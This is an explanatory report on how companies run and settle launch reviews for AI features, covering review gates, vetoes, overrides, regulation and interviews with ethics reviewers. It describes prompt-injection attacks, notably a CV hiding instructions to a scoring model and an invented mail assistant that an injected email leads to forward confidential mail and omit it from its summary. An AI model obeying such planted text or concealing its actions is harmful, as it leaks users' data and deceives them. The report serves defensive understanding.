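# How product teams and security reviewers settle disputes over shipping AI features

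## What a launch review is, and why AI features are hard to review

A launch review is the set of checks a software company runs on a new feature before release, and the decision that follows. Companies held these reviews long before large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They now also review LLM integrations, which are product features that send a user's or a company's data to an LLM and then show the output or act on it. Examples include inbox summaries and support chatbots that can issue refunds.

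In the review, the product team meets with reviewers from outside the team. The product team consists of the managers, engineers and designers who build the feature and are responsible for its launch date and use. A security reviewer looks for ways someone could attack the feature or make it leak data, and a safety reviewer looks for harm it could do even if no one attacks it.

Product managers and security reviewers get credit for different things. A product manager who ships on time to many users has a result to point to. A reviewer succeeds when an incident doesn't happen, which nobody can count, while a failure has a date and perhaps the reviewer's name on the sign-off. A month's delay therefore looks worse to the product manager than to the reviewer. Staffing adds to the strain. In the talk *A Developer's Guide to Making Security Reviews Suck Less*, Dicken (2026), a security director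 at the software company GitLab, told developers that security teams generally grow more slowly than the rest of engineering and that reviews are only part of their job.

### The usual course of a review

GitLab's published *Application Security Review Process* follows a common order. The product team first explains what it is building, what data the feature touches and who can access it. Security staff then decide how thorough the review should be. GitLab's *Security Review Framework* scores a feature on the sensitivity of its data, its exposure, its effect on the system's architecture and the size of the planned launch announcement.

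The next step is the threat model, a written account of who might attack the feature, how, and what would stop them. Developers and security staff write it together under GitLab's *AppSec Threat Modeling Process*. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes threat modeling as shifting attention from how a product should work to how people might abuse it, and argues that security costs much less at the design stage than later.

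Reviewers then read the code and attack a running copy of the feature. They write up each finding and rank it by severity, which usually combines how bad the outcome would be with how easily an attacker could cause it. The product team fixes some findings, disputes others and asks to postpone the rest. Much of the bargaining is over the severity rank. *Security Architecture*, a page on a security practitioner's own site, describes architects and application teams agreeing on a severity rating that was "far too generous to the application". In the process it outlines, a separate risk manager must also accept the rating.

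Sign-off closes the review, but GitLab warns its developers that a review does not prove their code is secure. GitLab's *AppSec Review Template Process* has reviewers specify a time for a follow-up because the component will usually keep changing.

### Advice, gates and vetoes

Some reviews are only advisory, so the product team hears the findings and may ship anyway. GitLab's human reviews work this way, though GitLab's *AI Security Working Group* (2025) set a goal of automated checks that block AI code below a defined standard. A gate is a review that a feature must pass before release. A veto is the power to stop a launch. An override is a senior person's decision to launch despite a reviewer's objection, and a veto is final only if nobody can override it. A company can have a gate without a final veto if every feature goes through review but a vice-president can still approve one that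 a reviewer rejected. Escalation passes an unresolved dispute to a more senior person or committee.

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to ship with a known, unfixed problem. The US government has a formal model for this, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, defines an *authorizing official* as a senior official who formally assumes responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. NIST describes the decision to authorise the system as one to "explicitly accept the risk". A risk acceptance names the problem and its owner. An override can have the same effect on users but may leave no record of either.

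### Why language models strain the process

Reviewers of ordinary software assume that a test that passes today will pass tomorrow unless somebody changes the code, but a language model may pass a test one day and fail it the next with no change. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks among them, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the output varies even then. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in models, the lab ran an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The variation disappeared only when the lab changed the software so that the way the server grouped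 requests no longer affected the calculation.

A passed test gives a reviewer only an estimate of how often an AI feature fails. Suppose a hostile message fools a feature once in a hundred tries. A tester who sends it 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no failure (0.99 to the power of 20). Even 300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate for that one message is below about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence.

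Prompt injection is a harder problem. It happens when someone places text in an email, page or file and a language model wrongly obeys it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why older remedies fail. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database strictly as data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instruction and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens. In David C's example, a job candidate hides text in a CV that tells a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. He says the flaw may never be fully fixed, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining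 risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". OpenAI takes a similar view of its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Models have become harder to fool, though. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers making a single attempt would probably do worse. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from that contest worked on recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling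 Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, then used AI agents to search for new attacks, and the most robust model they tested held out in only 66 of 100 scenarios. They had switched off the outer defences that normally surround Google's models, so the figure applies to the model alone, not a finished product. Still, a product team can reduce this problem but not eliminate it, so a rule such as "fix every high-severity finding before launch" doesn't make clear whether a feature can launch.

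The model behind a feature can also change while the feature's code stays the same. Most product teams rent a model from a provider, which can alter it without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 prompts several times each on a series of Claude models. One model wrote a database function that passed every test, but the version of the function it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The trial was small and partly manual, and they concede that outsiders can rarely tell a silent update from ordinary randomness.

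Announced changes cause trouble too. Providers retire old models on their own schedule, and Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, estimated that 82% of open-source projects' moves away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the messages describing those code changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, the kind of test that would show what the new model does worse. Companies with a launch review may do better, but they still need to test a newer model even if its average score is higher. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found updates that raised average accuracy while breaking individual cases, and no single signal that predicted which cases would break. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that grade search results, the losses depended on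 both the model and the prompt, and were as low as 2.3% for one minor Gemini update. *AI Assurance* (2026) concludes that a change of model should count as a release in its own right, which would mean that most features soon need a new sign-off.

Even with perfect measurements, the two sides would have no standard threshold for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares AI with older industries. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear regulator calls a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI models have nothing comparable. Many argue from marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a baseline they choose themselves. Where numerical thresholds exist,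 companies set their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that would deploy a system if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. These documents concern whole models, and a product team adding a mail feature has even less guidance. NIST's *Acceptable Risk* defines acceptable risk as whatever falls within each organisation's own appetite and tolerance.

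### An invented example: the mail assistant

Suppose a company that runs a mail service wants to launch an assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarises it and sends replies by itself. The threat model starts with the fact that anyone can put text in front of this assistant by sending the user an email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses such cases by looking for a source, which lets an attacker influence the system (here, incoming mail), and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (here, sending replies).

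The reviewer sends a test account an ordinary-looking message with a hidden instruction, then asks the assistant to deal with the unread mail. In 4 of 200 runs, the assistant forwards a confidential message to an outside address and doesn't mention this in its summary. The reviewer ranks the finding as high severity because an attacker needs only the victim's address and the victim would notice nothing. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that such messages already appear in real mail, and *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) gives Microsoft's count of the attempts it had caught.

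The product team answers that the 2% figure comes from a laboratory test by someone who knew how the assistant worked, and that the service already filters phishing. It adds that without automatic replies the feature is just another summariser, and that marketing has announced the date. Dicken warns developers against replying "That will never happen", but this team makes a better argument, that people fall for phishing too and the company still runs a mail service. That is a marginal-risk argument, and the company has no rule for deciding whether 2% is too much.

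NIST lists the general responses to a risk as accepting, avoiding, mitigating, sharing or transferring it. For the mail assistant, the choice is among five outcomes.

The company can block the launch. The product team then misses its date and may lose the feature, because the flaw has no complete fix. The reviewer loses goodwill and has to say what evidence would lift the block, which is hard for the same reason.

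One option is to remove a capability, so that the assistant drafts replies and the user sends them. David C endorses a rule to this effect: a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. The team gives up the automation it meant to sell, and the reviewer accepts the remaining risk that a hostile email can still distort a summary. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, the injected text made an assistant hide an urgent deadline from its user. A narrower restriction would keep automatic replies but have ordinary code refuse any recipient outside the existing conversation. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for such checks. Every defence it tested that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter in application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Limiting what the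 assistant can read would help less. Slack, the workplace messaging company, lets its assistant see only what the user can see, but the attacker here is already working through the user's own access.

With a confirmation step, the assistant can still send messages, but it first shows the user the recipient and the text and waits for approval. OpenAI designed its browser agent to do this before it sends an email. The product team loses speed, which was much of the appeal. Instead of a technical barrier, the reviewer gets a safeguard that depends on busy people reading a dialog box. Ordinary code also has to generate the text in the dialog box, because a model under an attacker's influence may misdescribe what it is about to do.

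Or the company can release the assistant to a small group, perhaps its own staff or 1% of users. The product team keeps its date but reaches fewer people. The reviewer accepts some risk to real users in exchange for evidence, which may be weak because attackers have little reason to target a feature that hardly anyone has.

Last, an executive can accept the risk in writing and ship the feature. The product team gives up almost nothing, although someone on its side of the company is now named as responsible for the consequences. The reviewer doesn't get the fix but does get a record of the decision, which is more useful if it has an expiry date and requires someone to watch for attacks.

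### Security reviewers and safety reviewers

Safety reviewers, who include responsible-AI, ethics and child-protection staff, would ask other questions about the same assistant. They might ask whether it could answer a suicidal friend's message with a cheerful brush-off, or whether it would help a user send fifty threatening replies to a former partner. Neither case involves a break-in, and the assistant may be working as designed.

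The two kinds of reviewer also argue from different evidence. A security reviewer can often show a working attack that the product team can reproduce. A safety reviewer more often has to estimate how many people a behaviour will hurt and how badly, and colleagues can dispute that estimate even when they agree on the facts. Much of the public record of launch disputes concerns safety reviewers, while arguments over security findings mostly stay inside the company, so an ethics team's experience is only indirect evidence of how a security team would fare.

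Both kinds of dispute raise three questions: who can stop a launch, how people come to see an objection as a warning or as obstruction, and which review arrangements have kept harmful features from reaching users.

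## Who can stop a launch, according to companies' written rules

### Microsoft's security sign-off

Microsoft's oldest published release rules give a security reviewer almost a veto. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* introduced the company's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which adds security tasks to each phase of product development. A team independent of the developers carries out a Final Security Review before release.

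Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 guide to the SDL's release stage, describes the security review at that stage. Over a few days to six weeks, a security advisor examines the threat models, the bugs the team has postponed and the results of the security tools. If the team has fixed everything, the advisor certifies the product. If some requirements remain unmet, the two sides can agree on exceptions, which they log. The team must then address these in the next release. If the two sides can't agree, the advisor can't approve the product and it can't ship.

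The product team can then meet the requirements or escalate. To escalate, the team and the advisor write a joint report describing the risk and the reason for the dispute. The report typically goes to the executive who runs the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company.

Those executives can override the advisor's veto, but nothing ships while the dispute is open, so the product team has to take the dispute to them and justify its position in writing. The advisor also helps write the material the executives read. The guide doesn't cover what happens if the two executives disagree.

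Under the guide, no product may pass with a known vulnerability, even one of low severity. That rule would be awkward for an AI feature like the mail assistant in the earlier example, which would need an exception every time because prompt injection has no complete fix. Microsoft cautions that the guide isn't the exact process it follows for all products, and the text is a decade older than most LLM features. Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, which covers the company's online services, describes a similar final check, in which a security manager and a privacy manager must both verify each required task before release.

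### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's safety reviewers have their own gate, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a study of how Microsoft teams test LLM features, gives the clearest account of the DSB as a requirement for product teams. Four of its six authors worked at Microsoft Research. The researchers interviewed 26 people, mostly managers, engineers and data scientists, and then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. Of the 332 responses, 182 were to the section on LLMs.

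According to the study, a team must get DSB approval before it releases any LLM feature, and again after each significant change, such as a move to a new model. The evidence is a statement in the study and interviews with a manager and an engineer. The manager named the DSB and privacy reviews among the reasons that releases take longer. The engineer said that after a model change, the team repeats its offline evaluation, does red teaming (attacking the system or trying to make it misbehave), gets DSB approval and only then runs an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at random. A team that follows this order can't use a live experiment to avoid the review. Because the rule covers model changes, it also applies when a feature's behavior changes but its code doesn't.

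It's less clear what the board judges. Nahar and colleagues say its main role is to confirm that teams have followed Microsoft's standard responsible-AI checks. A board with that role can refuse a team that skipped its red teaming, but it may have weaker grounds for refusing one that did all the tests and got a worrying result. The interviewees worked on the products, not on the board, and the study doesn't cover how often the DSB refuses or who can overrule it.

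In an earlier statement, prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the DSB somewhat differently, as a joint board with OpenAI whose processes dated from 2021. The board reviewed frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, when they crossed capability thresholds that the two companies had set together. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the model inside each product. The board's job may have grown between 2023 and 2024, or employees may have used its name for the product review as well. The difference matters for who holds the veto, because a joint board includes people from the company that supplies the model.

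Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and the system then sends them matching requirements. Because the product team's own answers help decide how much scrutiny the product gets, this step needs quality controls, which Microsoft says it has added.

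The Sensitive Uses program received more than 450 cases in the same period. It handles AI that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The mail assistant might qualify if reviewers expected it to answer suicidal messages badly, but its leaks of confidential mail would more naturally go to the security review.

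These totals don't show how many products the reviewers turned down, but one of the report's case studies describes a review that changed a product. Testers of the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that it could draw children when a prompt only implied them, as in a request for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

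Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes a more senior forum for hard cases, the Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. A committee of the board of directors oversees the whole program. For Microsoft's own frontier models, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires staff to prepare a written case that the model's risk is low or medium after safeguards and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, then make the final decision. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, though under this framework a safety reviewer can only supply evidence for a pause, not order one.

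### GitLab moves from advice towards a gate

At GitLab, by contrast, a developer can merge a code change without security approval. The company calls its reviews "guardrails instead of a gate", and one of its principles for security staff is "Find ways to say Yes". It also expects that some features, especially low-priority ones, will never get a full review.

A newer policy, GitLab's *Support for features in different stages of development*, adds a later gate at general availability, when a feature leaves beta and becomes a regular part of the product. It requires beta features to have a plan for handling vulnerabilities and another for audit logging. According to GitLab's summary of the policy change, a feature must complete a security review before general availability. It can't ship with a vulnerability in the top two severity ranks unless the executive group accepts the risk. A vice-president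 can approve exceptions when a feature moves from experiment to beta.

The two sets of rules can coexist because developers can merge code for a feature long before it reaches general availability. The new policy doesn't give the reviewer a full veto, though. It requires a completed review but not a favourable one, and the severity rank determines whether the launch is blocked. If the mail assistant's team persuades the reviewer to move the forwarding attack from the second rank to the third, the feature can ship without any executive hearing about it.

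GitLab's test might help settle such arguments. A risk blocks general availability if it would lead the company to rush out a patch afterwards. The product team then can't accept a flaw before launch that it would treat as an emergency later. The test works less well for prompt injection, since there may be no patch.

It is unclear how far this gate operates in practice. GitLab's *Update product development flow and associate security handbook page* would add the gate to the staff handbook, but the update is a draft. The company's risk-scoring framework is also a draft. GitLab says the framework is in a dry run and that an exception procedure will come before reviews become mandatory.

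Under the draft scoring, the mail assistant would get 4 points for direct access to personal data, 4 for being open to every logged-in user, 3 for relying on an outside service and 3 for being new. Its total of 14 would make it high risk, so security staff would review it. The most prominent kind of launch announcement would add 3 points and make it critical, a category that starts at 15. Features that score below 12 go to self-service, where the product team works through checklists and automated scans. For a critical feature, the draft allows ten days each for the design review, the code review and the final verification, so a team that asks for a review two weeks before its announced date has already created a conflict.

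GitLab's *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process* also covers exceptions to the company's security policies in general. A request needs approval from the requester's department head or the people who maintain the policy, depending on the type of request. The policy's owner then weighs the risk, checks that other controls make up for the gap and records a decision. GitLab logs the exception and reviews it as its expiry date approaches. If "the business" disagrees with the decision, it can appeal. The legal department then writes an opinion on the risks of granting the exception, and the chief executive and chief financial officer decide. The process doesn't describe an appeal for a security employee who thinks the company should have refused an exception.

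GitLab's *Application Vulnerability Management Procedure*, an older page, gives security leadership the final say on accepting risk. GitLab's documents name at least three final decision-makers, depending on whether the dispute is over a known vulnerability, a policy exception or a feature's move to general availability. A reviewer who wants to object first has to work out which kind of dispute it is.

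### Google's engineers and Meta's questionnaire

Google's best-known published launch rules are about reliability. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, describes launch coordination engineers, gatekeepers who advise product teams, take them through a checklist and sign off launches they consider safe. "Safe" mostly means that the service will stay up and won't bring down other services, although the checklist includes a security design review and a security audit of the code. The team averaged five engineers and handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years.

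The book also describes a way to stop releases without a veto. The product team and the reliability engineers agree in advance on an error budget, which is how much failure a service may have in a given period. The team can keep releasing while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, releases stop until reliability recovers. This works because both sides accept the number before there is a particular launch to argue about. A company could set a similar budget for successful prompt injections, but it would have to agree on an acceptable rate first and be able to detect the attacks that succeed.

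In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which covered privacy and harm to users. Previously, human reviewers had to approve important changes to Meta's apps before they reached users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, along with a list of risks and the requirements it must meet before launch. The team itself then confirms that it has met them.

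Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audits those decisions, and that it would keep using human experts for "novel and complex issues". NPR's documents suggested a wider plan, with Meta considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts can be true if the questionnaire classes most changes in those areas as low-risk.

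Microsoft and GitLab also use questionnaires to sort features, and a wrong answer in any of the three systems can cause a feature to be sorted incorrectly. Meta's plan differs because the software also issues the decision, so human reviewers can't object to launches that are never sent to them.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks cover whole models and severe harms, such as help with building biological weapons. They don't provide a reviewer for a company that uses one of these models in an email assistant. But they set out more clearly than most product rules what happens after an internal safety group gives its advice.

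Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends whether to deploy it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Because directors don't attend launch meetings, they depend on others to tell them about a disagreement in time to use that power.

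Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether to deploy a model. Staff first wrote a report on the model's capabilities and collected comments from inside and outside the company. Before going ahead, the two executives had to send their decision and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects directors. The policy did not explicitly give either body the power to reverse a particular launch, although a board can always overrule the executives it appoints. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with one that relies more on published risk reports.

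The table covers each company's stated procedure. "Not stated" means that the rules described above name nobody.

| Company and rule | Who reviews or advises | Who can block | Who can override | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Final Security Review (2012) | Security advisor | Security advisor, by withholding approval | Senior executives, after escalation | Exceptions and a joint escalation report |
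| Microsoft, DSB, as described by Nahar and colleagues | DSB | DSB | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, frontier models (2026) | Governance and evaluation staff | Executive officers or their delegates | Not stated; the board has oversight | Capability assessments and a written case for release |
| GitLab, general availability | Security reviewers | Nobody by name; an unfinished review or a severe flaw blocks | Executive group | Executive risk acceptance |
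| Google, launch coordination (2016) | Launch coordination engineers | The same engineers | Not stated | Launch checklist |
| Meta, automated review (2025) | Software; human experts in some cases | Software, by setting requirements | Not stated | Questionnaire and list of requirements |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board | Capability and safeguard reports |
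| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) | Internal and external experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated; the board and trust get notice | Capability report and reviewers' comments |

Reviewers can block a launch on their own authority in only three of the eight rows, and in one of those, Microsoft's security review, executives can overrule them. The written rules don't cover whether anyone can overrule the other two, the DSB and Google's launch engineers. A chief executive can normally overrule any employee whether or not a handbook mentions it, so the lack of a written override doesn't make their veto final. Where an override is written down, reviewers at least know who would make the decision.

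### Outside evaluators

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

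These terms cover access and publication, and neither company said its evaluators could block a launch. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but those examiners report to an authority that can restrict what the bank does, while embedded evaluators can only publish. The prospect of publication may still help an employee who objects to a launch, because executives who override a warning now have to consider that an outsider may have seen it and may write about it. The effect is weaker if the report comes out after the launch.

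### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It doesn't give any employee a veto over a launch, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so a safety reviewer who finds that a launch would skip a promised step can now describe the omission as a legal problem. The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on the most serious risks and report a danger to the public or a violation of the act. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

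Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Laws of this kind have already changed what companies publish. In its change log, Microsoft links the February 2026 update of its frontier framework to the California and New York laws and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The update added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks Microsoft tracks, but Microsoft says it did not change operational policy. Employees who object can use internal channels, one of them anonymous, and Microsoft promises in the framework to protect them from retaliation.

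This does little to help the reviewer of the mail assistant, because the company in the example isn't a frontier developer and a leaked email is far below the scale of harm that SB 53 addresses.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more useful to that reviewer. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including remote processing that a product needs to work, though a service that runs only as a website may fall outside it. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main duties begin on December 11, 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks and put it on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

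From that date, an executive who accepts a risk in writing may be creating evidence that the company knew of an exploitable flaw. The act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operational conditions. The mail assistant's product team could still argue that its flaw doesn't meet that definition, since it has claimed all along that the reviewer's 2% came from a laboratory. Until regulators decide how to treat a flaw that can be exploited so rarely, the act gives the reviewer a reason to bring in the company's lawyers, who may be harder to overrule.

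### Whether anyone follows the rules

Written rules don't show whether a company follows them. People have alleged that Microsoft once bypassed the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), and press reports from 2023 described Google's AI ethics reviews as largely voluntary. Even when everyone complies, the documents don't record how often reviewers dropped objections because escalating them seemed pointless, or how often product teams abandoned features before review because they expected a refusal.

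Microsoft's 2012 guide lists, among its examples of an automatic failure, a team that falsely claims the SDL doesn't apply to its product and a team that claims to have passed the review and releases the software without the sign-off. These cases go straight to the executives, but users may already have the software by then.

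## Interviews with AI reviewers and product managers about who decides

In interviews with researchers, safety reviewers mostly describe their job as giving advice, even at companies that require a review before launch. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, give the most detailed account. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. The interviewees came from eight companies, and 18 worked at firms with at least 80,000 employees. Most were engineers, researchers or managers who measured harms, built testing tools and advised product teams, and some took part in formal launch reviews.

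### Measuring a harm and fixing it

The participants had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts the product team's work much, whereas fixing it can delay the launch or remove something the team wants to sell. One participant's group had added a fairness metric to the company's A/B testing platform, but the participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Many others could explain in detail how they found problems but knew little about how product teams weighed them afterwards.

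An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before its release date recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a release process. By the scientist's account, it required a review but had already decided to launch, so the review could change only details.

The paper's participant numbers show that the same scientist told several of its other stories about launches. In one, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people could misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the same function as an exciting selling point. After some bargaining, it kept the function and accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system. The scientist also described product teams that didn't give reviewers access to a version matching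 the one customers would use, so the only way to test the product properly was to write scripts that collected its outputs from outside.

One person's experience can't show how common such disputes are. The study also has no interviews with the product teams on the other side, who might say that the misuse was unlikely or the restriction too broad. Other participants reported similar bargains, though. Four described spreading fixes over several releases instead of demanding them all before launch. Two said their companies already knew about problems with generative AI products that later dominated the news, but hadn't made fixing them a priority.

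Many reviewers nonetheless thought the final decision belonged to someone else. Ahlawat and colleagues cite nine participants who saw accurate analysis as their main contribution and felt they lacked the background to decide on trade-offs. Some had perhaps adjusted to having no authority, but several seemed to endorse the arrangement. The scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, yet called leaving decisions to product managers "the right way for it to be done", because a model also has to be useful and cheap enough to run. That is a good reason for a manager to weigh a reviewer's findings against other goals, but not to decide before the findings arrive.

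### Three arguments that moved product teams

Reviewers who did persuade a product team usually relied on regulation, product quality or a crisis.

Arguments based on regulation worked best. One participant advised using the legal department as the arbitrator, because a single lawyer who says that a regulation requires something can overrule any number of executives who object. Citing a regulation lets reviewers point to a fine, a lawsuit or damage to the company's reputation instead of a speculative harm, and to identify who would impose the penalty. Some companies had set up teams to document their models or make how they delivered advertisements fairer, because existing or expected laws required it.

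The drawback is that reviewers then spend their time on whatever the law covers. Participants saw their teams shift resources to compliance from work on explaining models' decisions and giving users more control. One said the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for the people who would use its products. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since strengthened the legal argument, but only for the harms they address.

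A reviewer can also present a harm as a defect. On this view, a chatbot that insults customers or invents facts is a bad product, and fixing it helps the company sell more. An ethics manager at a social media company gave the hypothetical example of racial bias in how a platform lets creators earn money, which would damage users' trust and therefore the platform's growth. Some participants used this language to avoid arguing about values, while others believed that ethics and quality were the same thing. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), one reviewer said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and preferred to say, "I'm here to help you make a better product."

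This argument works best for harms that affect many users. An engineer in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team objected that such a "little sliver of content" wouldn't advance its main goals. The argument also fails when the person harmed isn't a user. If the mail assistant helps someone threaten a former partner, the sender may be satisfied with the product, and the former partner may not be a customer.

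Reviewers briefly gained real control during crises. During elections, public unrest or a run of bad press, product teams accepted changes they would normally have resisted, and one participant recalled being able to "be more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". Some of these changes lasted. An engineer built a way to tell apart kinds of sensitive content during high-risk periods, and it grew into a broader project. But a reviewer can't plan a launch review around a crisis, and by the time one arrives the harm has often reached users. Haste also produces crude fixes. One company introduced a company-wide blocklist before public demonstrations of upcoming products, and the list broke other systems.

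Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a play on the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a team is willing to release. They mean that a company acts on ethical problems that fit one of these arguments and seldom on others. A manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem poses no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would clearly hurt the product's results, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

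Reviewers knew this and trimmed their requests before making them, so some objections never reached a meeting. A company's records would therefore understate how much its reviewers disagreed with product teams.

A product team could defend this filter by arguing that laws set out what a society has agreed to forbid, that users can judge whether a product serves them, and that there is no obvious reason a reviewer's own moral views should override either. One participant had heard product teams complain about ethics staff telling them "what's right on our platform". The defence is weakest where no law covers the harm and the people harmed have no say in whether the product succeeds.

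### How optional reviews became required

At some companies, ethics staff first offered a review that product teams could ignore, and one participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get people to come. During this period, the reviewers learned which questions were useful, and the product teams got used to answering them. Then, with support from senior leaders, the review became a condition of release.

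In the more mature processes, product teams expected a responsible-AI review alongside those for privacy, accessibility and security. They wrote risk assessments and reported test results, sometimes separately for each audience that would receive the product. Participants said senior leaders read this material closely and sometimes asked whether a team had picked flattering data. Reviewers and product teams worked out together which changes had to be made before release and which could wait. The process resembles the Deployment Safety Board approval that Microsoft employees described in interviews.

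A required review makes a product team think about possible harms earlier, but it doesn't give the reviewer the final decision. The scientist whose findings supposedly didn't matter worked at a company that required reviews.

Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that new review procedures need leaders' support more than new testing tools do. Engineers can adopt a tool one team at a time, but a review has to bind even teams that would rather skip it. Reviewers therefore depend on executives for their authority, and executives can withdraw it. Several participants were laid off shortly before or after their interviews, and one said that an ethics team's work "can be wiped out overnight". Another participant's company laid off a senior ethics employee, among others, and a volunteer informally took on part of the work.

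The study recommends that companies measure whether reviews change anything. A company could track an override rate, which is how often it approves product changes that exceed a limit on bias. This rate would be more informative about the review process than the number of reviews completed.

### Whether product managers are the gatekeepers

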